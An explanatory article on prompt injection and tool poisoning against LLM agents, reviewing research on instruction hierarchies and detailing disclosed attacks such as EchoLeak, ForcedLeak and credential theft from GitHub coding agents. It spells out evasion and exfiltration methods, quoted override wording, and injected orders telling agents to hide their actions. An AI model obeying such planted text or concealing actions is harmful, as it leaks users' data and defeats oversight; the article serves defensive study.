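# Prompt injection and natural-language attacks on deployed LLM agents

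## How an agent comes to obey text written by a stranger

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). An attacker with no authority to instruct the model puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The text can be in an email, a web page or a file, and is often a plain sentence. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among attacks on LLM applications, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

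The attack matters most for LLM agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. If an agent follows a stranger's instruction, it can forward private mail or change files on its user's computer, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. That year Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro showed, on GPT-3 and applications built on it, that a user's text could make the model abandon the task its developer had set or reveal the developer's hidden instructions. In their attacks, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that an attacker could instead plant instructions in material that an application would later retrieve. Their attacks worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion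 tools. When a user opened a web page next to Bing Chat's sidebar, instructions hidden from the user on that page affected the model. They also pointed to email as a route, since anyone can send a message to an inbox. They observed that the attack takes less technical skill than most attacks on machine learning, costs little, and requires almost no knowledge of the model.

Security researchers call the older form of prompt injection direct and the newer form indirect. In direct injection, the person using the system types the hostile text. For example, a customer of a translation service might order it to do something other than translate, and the victim is the service's builder. In indirect injection, a third party writes the text, the agent reads it while working, and the victim is usually the user.

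A jailbreak also normally comes from the user, but it targets behaviour that the model's developer trained in, such as refusing to write a phishing email. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, add that a jailbreak often contradicts nothing in the prompt, while an injection overrides instructions there. The two categories overlap a little. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text poses as a more privileged source, such as the system prompt. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, keeps the two apart because developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking tend to ignore it, thinking that a rude or dangerous answer embarrasses the model vendor and doesn't concern them.

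### One loop and one growing sequence

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program assembles a prompt from its instructions and the user's request. Software splits the prompt into tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, and the model generates new tokens one after another. Its output is either a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or a message to the user, which ends the loop. After each tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This can take hundreds of calls. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so the text of a file the agent has read stays in the prompt at later steps, at least until the program has to condense the history to save space.

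This accumulated sequence is called the context. In Codex, it starts with a system message, tool definitions and the developer's instructions, followed by the user's messages, the model's output and tool results. Each item in the initial prompt has a role, and the roles rank from system (highest) through developer and user to assistant. Codex also gives the user role to text that the user did not type for the occasion, namely standing instructions gathered from several sources and a description of the working directory. Some tool definitions come from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other parties' tool servers. Whoever controls such a server can put instructions for the model in a tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning. These descriptions can rank high, as in harmony, the message format that OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss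 models, where function tools go in the developer message.

Software called a chat template turns all this into one string, with special control tokens around each message to show where it starts and whose it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a chat is still a sequence of tokens which the model continues. The markers are a convention, and two chat models in the guide use different ones even though they were trained from the same base model. If a programmer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the guide shows, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A marker therefore works by making some continuations more likely than others, an effect that comes from training and that nothing outside the model enforces.

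### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a command written in SQL, a database language that encloses text values in quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a command closes the value early, and the database runs the rest as code. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with an empty slot, and the database works out the command's structure before putting the visitor's text in the slot, so nothing the visitor types can run as a command.

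Only half of that cure is available for language models. The provider controls the chat template, and software can keep strangers from inserting genuine control tokens into an email, but nothing forces the model to treat the text between those tokens as data. A database engine follows a fixed grammar, so text in a slot cannot act as code. A language model computes its next token from everything in the context, including the email's text, and no rule sets the influence of that text to zero. Such a rule would also make the model useless for tasks like summarizing an email, where the output has to depend on the content. David C concludes that although developers can stop SQL injection completely, they may never be able to do the same for prompt injection.

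There is a second difference, and I think it gets less attention than it should.

Programmers can decide in advance which part of a database command is data. But a user may want an agent to act on what it reads, such as by following the setup steps in a project's configuration file or doing what a colleague's email asks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call these jobs context-dependent tasks in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress the content an agent reads, and that this approach fails when the task depends on that content.

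### Ranking the sources by training

A developer can train a model to treat sources differently even if no grammar can separate them. Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI, compared the models of 2024 to a computer on which every program runs with full system privileges. They proposed a ranking in which the developer's system message outranks the user, and the user outranks anything that arrives through a tool. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that agrees with the higher ones, such as a user's request that a car-sales bot speak Spanish.

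They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking using examples. For instructions that agree, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. A second language model wrote injections into web search results and was rewarded when they confused the first. The trained model did better on every security test they ran. Its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the training data included none. It also sometimes refused harmless requests.

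As a simplification, every instruction found in a tool result counted as hostile during training. This suits a search engine much better than an assistant whose tasks depend on context.

Such training makes a model more likely to resist attacks, especially those that resemble the training examples. Researchers therefore treat the separation of instructions and data as a matter of degree. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation for models that answer a single prompt and proposes a way to estimate it. Published training methods also distinguish fewer ranks of instructions than the products do. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published method goes beyond three or four ranks, though companies may well use unpublished methods with more.

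Ye and colleagues studied how role markers affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify a token's role from the activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in which they had moved the users' messages inside the markers for tool output. In the four models tested, the classifier still gave those messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. This suggests that the markers did not determine which role the models internally assigned to the text.

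The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. The researchers wrapped one fixed command, to send a secret file to an outside server, in 212 different framings, some of which declared that the text that followed came from the user. They hid the framed commands in web pages and had an agent summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file in 2% of cases where the command registered least as user text and in 70% of those where it registered most. Framings that declared the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% on this measure.

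This is good evidence that a claim about who is speaking can do part of what a marker should do. It is weaker evidence that the claim alone explains the effect, since a framing that sounds like the user may also be more persuasive in other ways. The researchers partly address this by comparing framings that all declared the user as the source. Those that registered more strongly as user text still succeeded more often. The researchers tested four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may distinguish sources better.

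Ye and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model can resist. It can detect that a command came from a web page, which protects against any wording. Or it can recognise a familiar attack, such as a request to upload a file of passwords, which protects only against wordings close to those in its training. The second way also hinders honest users, because a model that has learned to treat upload requests as attacks will treat their legitimate requests the same way.

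### An order in the inbox

In an example adapted from Wallace and colleagues, an assistant can read, send and forward mail. Its context begins with the builder's system prompt and the descriptions of the mail tools. The user then asks for a summary of the inbox. Everything in the context so far comes from someone entitled to give the assistant instructions.

The model responds with a call to read the first message. The agent program fetches the message and appends it to the context after a marker for tool output. In the first half of the email, Bob proposes a meeting at ten. The second half is an order to disregard earlier instructions and forward every message in the inbox to Bob's private address. At this point the order is just text in the context, with no more authority than the time of the meeting, and no mail has left the account.

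The program now sends the whole sequence back to the model. The model may respond with a call to read the second message, as the user's request requires, or with a call to the forwarding tool that contains Bob's address. The outcome depends on how much more the wording of the order influences the model than the marker and the training behind it do. If the model writes the forwarding call, an order that arrived as tool output becomes the assistant's own action and gains the user's authority. The call does not record which sentence in the context led to it.

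The program checks that the tool exists and the address is valid, then runs the call with the user's login. The mail server receives it as a request from the account's owner. The same call would be correct if the user had asked to send Bob the message. The program appends the confirmation to the context, which now contains a successful forwarding call, and the model can follow it with a second and a third. The model then writes the summary, which may mention the meeting at ten but not the forwarding.

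The order can be less blunt. In Willison's version, a friendly email addresses the assistant, claims that its owner told the sender to get in touch, and asks it to send the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. During the training described above, the attacking model found a still milder approach, a polite request to include a link in the answer. A filter that looks for the stock phrases of known attacks would catch neither, and David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can rephrase an order in endless ways.

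### The confused deputy

Computer security called this the confused deputy problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which customers could not modify. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler held one authority from the customer and another from the system. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to the file, but not which authority the request relied on.

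The mail assistant is the same kind of deputy, since it acts with the user's login and takes requests from a stranger as well as the user. Engineers can repair a compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what the deputy can do. He cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant would lose the forwarding tool as soon as it opened Bob's email, since Bob has no right to forward the user's mail. The user could then no longer have the assistant read a message and forward it in one step.

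Willison warns users about combining tools. He argues that an agent becomes dangerous when it can access private data, read text that an attacker can influence, and send data out. The mail assistant can do all three through a single tool connection. The channel for sending data out can be hard to notice. For example, an agent that loads an image from a web address can put stolen data in the address. Willison reports that vendors who learned of such attacks on their products usually blocked the channel. This stops the theft, but the model remains just as likely to follow the attacker's text.

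His rule is about stolen data, but an injection can do harm without stealing any. An order to delete the inbox works even if the agent has no way to send data out. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to make the recruiter's model approve it. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 aimed to change what the system did and only four aimed to extract confidential data.

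### What attackers can see and how researchers count success

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Software can use them to calculate how each change to the input shifts the output, and search for an adversarial suffix, an often unreadable string of tokens that changes the model's answer. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. Nearly everyone who attacks a commercial agent from outside has only black-box access. Wang and colleagues counted nine papers that assume white-box access and 28 that assume black-box access. Agents give outsiders more to observe than chatbots do, because their actions leave traces in logs, in stored memory and in the world; Bob, for example, can check his own inbox to find out whether his email worked.

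Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. This rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as an attempt and as a success. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on agents summarising a web page, and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. A standard injection, posing as a command from the user, succeeded 0–2% of the time, except against the small open model gpt-oss-20b, where it reached 26%. The 70% reported above comes from the same research and a similar task, but from the group of framings that worked best.

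Even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high risk. If each email had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 of them would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a model that resists one wording will usually resist near copies of it. The attacker therefore has to vary the text, which takes almost no effort in ordinary language.

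## Disclosed attacks on commercial agents

Security researchers who break a commercial agent usually report the flaw to its vendor, wait for a fix and then publish an account. The vendor may pay them a reward, called a bug bounty. The flaw may also get a CVE number, an entry in a public list of known software flaws, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. These accounts are evidence about whole products, because the attacker had to get text past the vendor's filters as well as the model, and then get the stolen data out.

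### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, a question, it searches the company's data (mailbox, stored files, internal sites, Teams chats) and puts the relevant passages in the model's context. Only employees can query Copilot, but outsiders can get text into that context by emailing an employee. Aim Labs, the research arm of a company that sells protection for AI applications, found that an attacker could steal data from the context with one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

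The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to catch injections before they reached the model. Aim got past it by writing the instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia attributes this to a shortage of real injections for training such classifiers. But more training data might not have been enough, because legitimate business email also often contains instructions to the recipient.

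For the attack to work, Copilot also had to retrieve the email. Search systems often turn each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question. A short email would match only a few questions, so Aim wrote a very long one, which a retrieval system would split into passages, and repeated the instructions under headings such as onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence. An employee who asked about any of these topics could bring the attacker's text into Copilot's context.

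The attacker's instructions were for Copilot to put the most sensitive information available into a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company makes the model use data from inside it. It is another example of the confused deputy problem, since an outsider exploits Copilot's access to that data.

Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter missed markdown links that give the address in a separate reference instead of right after the link's text. The victim would still have to click a link, so Aim switched to an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser would load images only from servers on a list set by Microsoft, which included SharePoint and Teams domains but not the attacker's server. Aim found a SharePoint address that would fetch outside content, but only if the victim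 had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams address worked without an invitation. When the browser requested the image from Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, which received the secret as part of the address.

The email also told its recipient never to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its cited sources.

Aim reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-32711, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim published its findings in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customer was affected, so this was a demonstration by researchers. He also calls it the first zero-click attack on a major AI application, meaning that the victim needn't open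 the email or click anything. Willison (2025), by contrast, describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

### Forms that anyone can fill in

Salesforce's Agentforce agents work on the customer records that companies keep in its software. A company can put a Web-to-Lead form on its website for potential customers, or "leads", to leave their contact details. In 2025 the security firm Noma used this form in an attack it named ForcedLeak. Noma's researchers put their injected instructions in the description field, which holds 42,000 characters, compared with 40 or 80 for the name fields. The instructions took effect only when an employee asked the agent about that lead.

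In Noma's attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the injected text looked like a short list of questions. According to Willison (2025), it included questions about how many leads there were, what colour red and yellow make, and what the leads' email addresses were, followed by a request for a preview image, labelled as a customer's logo, whose address would contain the answers. Noma had earlier used the colour question to establish that Agentforce would answer questions unrelated to Salesforce. The agent also had permission to read other leads' records, although it had little need for them to describe one lead.

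Salesforce, like Microsoft, had a list of domains that could supply images. One domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5 (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain*). Noma registered it and received the data there. Nudge Security dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025, the fix to 8 September and publication to 25 September. Salesforce recovered the domain and told Salesforce Ben that it had stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Noma, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), blamed both the expired domain's place on the list and the model's inability to tell data in its context from instructions, but the fix dealt only with the first problem.

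In April 2026 another firm, Capsule Security, announced that it had also stolen data from Agentforce through a public lead form. According to Claw Times (2026), Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default when an agent acts by email. That response suggests that the data left by email this time, which a list of trusted web addresses would not prevent.

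At the same time, Capsule announced a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, text in a SharePoint form field overrode the agent's system instructions and made the agent send data out through an email action that its builder had connected. Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026.

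The vulnerability, CVE-2026-21520, has a severity score of 7.5. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the official record, classifies it as command injection, a category for programs that fail to neutralise special elements in a command. The category fits poorly because an attack written in plain sentences contains no special elements to neutralise.

Reports disagree about how well the patch worked. Claw Times writes that data could still leak after the patch. Adversa AI writes that controls detected the theft but did not block it, which would be a monitoring failure and not necessarily a failure of the patch. Adversa AI's account is more specific, and the claim that the patch failed needs better support than a secondary news site.

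### Coding agents on GitHub

Programmers use GitHub to store code, report problems in "issues" and propose changes in "pull requests". Its Actions service can run jobs automatically when an issue or pull request arrives, and some projects let an LLM agent do the job. The agent reads an outsider's text while running on a machine that also holds the project's passwords and access keys. In April 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) showed how to steal those keys from three such agents. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped Guan extend the attack beyond the first agent.

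That first agent was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems. Its program pasted the pull request's title directly into the prompt and did not limit the tools Claude could use. In the title, Guan wrote text that appeared to end the material under review, followed by commands. Claude ran the commands, found the keys in the machine's settings and published them on the pull request as a security finding.

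Google's Gemini CLI Action reads issues and their comments. ThreatCluster reports that the researchers added a fake "trusted content" section after the real outside material, and that the agent then posted its own access key in a public comment. Only its wording marked the section as trusted, as in the framings that Ye and colleagues tested.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack, because GitHub had added three protections outside the model:

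- It removed sensitive settings from the environment in which the agent ran commands. Guan had the agent read them from other programs on the same machine, which still had them.
- It scanned the agent's work for text shaped like a key. Guan had the agent encode the keys first, so that they no longer had that shape.
- A firewall blocked most outside addresses. GitHub itself was naturally allowed, and the agent saved the encoded keys in a file and submitted it as a proposed change.

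The instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so a maintainer saw only a harmless debugging request and assigned it to Copilot. The other two agents did not need a maintainer to assign them work, because an automatic job could start as soon as the text arrived.

Anthropic rated the severity of the flaw in its product 9.4 and paid $100. It blocked the command Guan had used and expanded its security documentation, but stated that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that a different command gets the same information, and recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of those it may not. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report, saying it knew of the issue and could not reproduce the attack. It reopened the report and paid $500 after Guan showed that the product contained code meant to prevent this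 theft.

Guan's attacks were also demonstrations. Not every project was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from jobs started by pull requests from forks, although some projects override this.

### Web addresses as the way in and the way out

Three more disclosures followed between June and August 2026. In *SearchLeak* (2026), from the data security company Varonis, the victim clicks a link to Microsoft's real website that ends in text Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search accepts as a prompt. Varonis combined this with two familiar web faults. The victim's browser processed code in Copilot's answer before Copilot had made it harmless, and an attacker could make a Microsoft server contact the attacker's own server. The second fault bypassed the browser's list of permitted servers, much as the Teams address had in EchoLeak a year earlier. An attacker could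 obtain emails, meeting details and login codes. According to Varonis in Computing's *SearchLeak attack turns Copilot Enterprise into an insider threat*, removing any one of the three faults would have stopped the attack.

A prompt that arrives in a link takes the place of a message from the user, so training a model to distrust web pages and tool results offers little protection against it. In August, Varonis reported another flaw of this type, this one in the consumer version of Copilot. A crafted link ran a prompt without the user's consent and extracted personal data. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an incident summary written by an AI system, adds that the researchers found the flaw by questioning Copilot. Microsoft patched the flaw the same month.

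In the July case, Claude's tool for opening web pages let it follow links on pages it had opened. Willison (2026) describes how researchers used this to extract a user's personal information. They wrote on their page that, because of the tool's limitations, Claude would have to look for the user's profile one letter at a time, and they provided a link for each letter. Each link Claude opened revealed another letter to the site's owner. The researchers obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Their site showed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying that it had already found the problem, and stopped Claude from following links inside fetched pages.

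### Persuasive text and ordinary faults

All of these attacks persuaded the agent with readable text, usually by disguising it as material the agent handles every day. The EchoLeak email read like office guidance, and the ForcedLeak text read like a customer's enquiry. The page in the Claude attack gave a technical reason for an odd procedure, as a real help page might. Guan argues that extra layers of defence failed on GitHub because the agent has to read issues and pull requests to do its job, so the attack arrives as legitimate input. He compares this to phishing, which still works because employees have to read mail from strangers.

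Most of the requests were modest, such as listing leads, loading an image or opening a link. Agents do these things for honest users, so training agents to refuse dangerous requests would not have covered them. The harm came from what the surrounding software then allowed, through faults that engineers know how to find and repair. An expired domain stayed on a list of allowed domains, a filter missed one way of writing a link, and a code-review agent could run any command on a machine that held many keys.

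Salesforce and Anthropic fixed these flaws by limiting a tool, requiring a confirmation or closing a channel, much as Willison had reported of vendors in earlier cases. Such fixes help because removing one fault can break an attack that chains several, as SearchLeak did. But each fix protects only one route, and attackers used the lead form at Salesforce and the prompt in a link at Microsoft again within months.

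### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues, among them the security expert Bruce Schneier, argue that the name "prompt injection" now hides how much some attacks do after the text gets in. They prefer "promptware", a prompt that behaves like malicious software. A first version of their paper, by Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, appeared in January 2026. The version of February divides an attack into seven stages, adapted from a model that security teams use for ordinary intrusions:

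1. Initial access: the hostile text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the text has the model find out which data and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives in a mailbox, a document or the agent's memory and takes effect again later.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
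6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the agent steals data, moves money or runs the attacker's code.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. ChatGPT ZombAI, an October 2024 demonstration, used five stages. A web page caused ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory, and the saved instruction made it repeatedly check GitHub for new ones. The demonstration achieved command and control through prompts alone, as did only one other case in the collection, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot called Reprompt.

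The collection covers 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, with entry points including emails, web pages and a malicious tool server. According to the abstract, at least 21 passed through four or more stages. The paper's table adds up to 22: none of the 3 from 2023, 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 after that. No attack went beyond five stages.

These counts depend on a broad definition of a stage. EchoLeak counts as four stages partly because an email sitting in a mailbox until Copilot retrieves it is treated as persistence. Five of the 22 cases reach four stages only because of this rule. Without them, 17 multi-stage attacks remain, and the share still rises from five of twelve in 2024 to twelve of twenty-one in 2025–2026. The rise is also among attacks that the team considered prominent. Researchers who want attention for a new finding have a reason to go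 further than earlier researchers did, whether or not criminals are doing the same.

The stages are still useful to a defender who expects some hostile text to get through. Brodt and colleagues found many proposed defences against the first two stages and far fewer against the later ones, including none against reconnaissance.

### What the published cases leave out

Researchers publish the attacks that worked. None of these accounts gives the number of wordings that failed first or how often the final one succeeded, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from them. Ravia writes that the headings in the email were enough to get it retrieved on various topics, which is evidence that the method could work but little evidence of how reliably. One exception in the collection of Brodt and colleagues is Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. The 482nd attempt to persuade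 it to hand over money succeeded in November 2024, and it transferred about $47,000. The disclosures described above, by contrast, were all demonstrations by researchers.

No victims are known, but a company whose data was stolen this way might never find out. EchoLeak's email included an instruction for Copilot not to cite it, and Guan notes that stolen keys can also end up in a log that few people read.

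Public records also miss many flaws. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Guan, but none issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register. Of Capsule's two findings, the one in Copilot Studio got a CVE and the one in Agentforce did not, although CSO Online (2026) reports that the researchers considered it critical. A count of CVEs would therefore understate the number of flaws and mostly reflect vendors' policies. The finders also have their own interests. Aim sells a product against the kind of attack it discovered, which is a good reason to discount claims about a breakthrough, though not to doubt the technical steps.

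### Why nobody needed a suffix

None of the 36 entries lists an adversarial suffix found by optimisation. A few attacks used text that people cannot easily read, such as invisible characters or words drawn in symbols, but this text disguised ordinary instructions. The hidden orders on GitHub were also ordinary instructions.

These disclosures don't show that suffixes fail against commercial agents. Someone looking for a flaw starts with the easiest method and stops when it works. If a polite list of questions gives access to a customer database, there is no reason to rent computers to search for a string of tokens, and a bounty of a few hundred dollars would not pay for much searching. A suffix would also have added little, since researchers developed suffixes mainly to overcome refusals, and Brodt and colleagues point out that when an injection asks for something the model would do anyway,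 getting the text into the context may be enough.

For the EchoLeak email, Aim considered altering characters at random so that the text would match more questions. Ravia likens this idea to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard method for finding suffixes with a model's gradients. The language model would still understand the altered text, while the search system would place each copy somewhere different. In a test on an OpenAI embedding model, a text and its altered copy had a similarity of only 0.7, lower than that between greeting cards and the philosophy of science. But Aim did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not work out which alterations would spread the copies well. It wrote plain headings instead, which were sufficient.

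Both explanations apply here. Aim lacked the inside knowledge that the technical method required, and did not need it because ordinary language worked. However, the example is about getting an email retrieved, and the alterations were random rather than guided by a gradient search. Aim had no reason to test whether an optimised suffix could have made Copilot's model follow the injected instructions.

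## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

Most agents load the descriptions of all their tools before the user asks for anything, so an attacker who runs a tool server usually doesn't need to get the agent to retrieve the injected text. Aim Labs, by contrast, had to fill a long email with headings so that Copilot would retrieve some part of it.

### What an agent loads when it connects

MCP links a client, which is part of the program the user works in, to a server that offers tools. Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor contain clients. Most servers are small programs that users install on their own computers. When a client connects, it requests a list of tools from the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the official specification, defines what each entry contains: a name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema, which lists the tool's parameters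 and can describe each in words. An entry can also have annotations, such as a hint that the tool only reads data.

The client passes each tool's name, description and schema to the model, which needs them to choose a tool and fill in its parameters. The description is free text of any length. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) inspected the code of eleven frameworks for building agents and found that all of them put descriptions into the model's context without checking them. Users normally see much less, sometimes only the tool's name.

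A poisoned tool can do harm without ever running, because its description stays in the context at every step, next to the user's request and the descriptions of the other tools. If the description includes a false rule about sending email, the model may apply that rule when it calls a legitimate email tool. The legitimate tool then does the damage with the user's permissions, as in the confused deputy problem. Someone monitoring which tools run would see no calls to the attacker's server.

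### The adding tool

The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" in April 2025 and demonstrated it on Claude Desktop and Cursor. Willison (2025) gives a simplified version in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. The tool adds two numbers but has an unneeded third parameter, a text field for a side note. According to the description, the tool won't work unless the agent first reads a private configuration file and passes its contents as the side note. The description also includes a request not to mention the file, so as not to upset the user.

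An agent that follows the hidden instruction reads the file and writes its contents into the tool call as a side note. In Willison's version, the server sends the side note to an outside address and returns the correct sum, so the user still gets the answer they wanted.

Here the instructions were in the description from the start, so a careful user could have found them before installing the tool. An attacker can reduce the risk of detection by publishing a harmless tool, waiting for people to approve it, and then changing its description. Security researchers call this a rug pull. They call it tool shadowing when one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool.

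Invariant combined a rug pull with shadowing in an attack on WhatsApp messages. The user had connected a legitimate WhatsApp server and a second server with a tool that offered a fact of the day. After approval, the second server replaced the tool's description with rules for sending WhatsApp messages. According to these rules, every message had to go to a proxy number, which would forward it, and the proxy needed a list of recent chats to verify the user's identity. The number belonged to the attacker, so an agent that followed the rules would use the legitimate server to send the attacker the user's message history.

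### Measuring how often agents comply

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark for this attack. It uses 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Language models drafted poisoned tools for each server, and people checked the drafts. Each of the more than 1,300 test cases pairs a poisoned tool with a harmless request, such as creating a file. The researchers put the poisoned description in the system prompt with the server's real tools and examined the call that the tested model wrote in response.

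An attack succeeded if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the attacker's action. A call to the poisoned tool counted as a failure because it would be easier to notice. The test ended once the model wrote the call, so it measured whether models complied, not whether anything was stolen.

The attack success rate averaged 36.5% over 20 model settings and was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hidden text, but in 18.9% of failures the description still misled it into calling the poisoned tool.

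Attacks that changed one value in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, had the highest success rate, at 46.7%. Attacks that used a rule to make the agent take an extra step first, such as reading a key before any file operation, succeeded 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed recipient is harder for a model to detect because the call still matches the user's request.

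A poisoned description also has to be worded for its place in the context. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark in which the attack arrives in a tool's output, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against the small model Qwen3-8b, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time with the model's reasoning mode on and 0% with it off, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for the texts written for MCPTox. A tool result is the newest text in the context when the model reads it, while a description is one of many that the model read before it had a task. The researchers conclude that a poisoned description should state when to act, what to do, and a believable reason for doing it.

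Adding emphasis raised attack success much less. A tag that marked the text as important raised the average success rate by 2.0 percentage points, and an order to ignore earlier instructions raised it by 2.6. But with the tag, attacks that changed a parameter succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 6.4% of the time, down from 47.7%. Since the rest of the text was the same, this suggests that the model had learned to treat the tag as a sign of an attack.

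### Are more capable models easier to fool?

Wang and colleagues also report that more capable models are often more susceptible, because they follow instructions better. Their main evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have an optional reasoning mode where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

| Qwen3 model size (parameters) | ASR without reasoning | ASR with reasoning |
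|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning more than doubled the attack success rate at every model size. The rate didn't rise or fall steadily with size, since the 14-billion-parameter model was the hardest to fool and the largest model resisted better than the 32-billion one. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) makes a similar argument, which it calls the "Paradox of Capability". In its tests, GPT-4o followed the hidden instructions nearly every time, while attacks on weaker models sometimes failed because the models couldn't carry out several steps. This protection disappears as models improve, unless developers also train them to resist.

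In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios, running each model through eleven frameworks and OpenAI's plain API. The agents had working tools and a folder containing a planted secret, and a separate server recorded any data that reached the attacker's address. Hidden instructions succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%.

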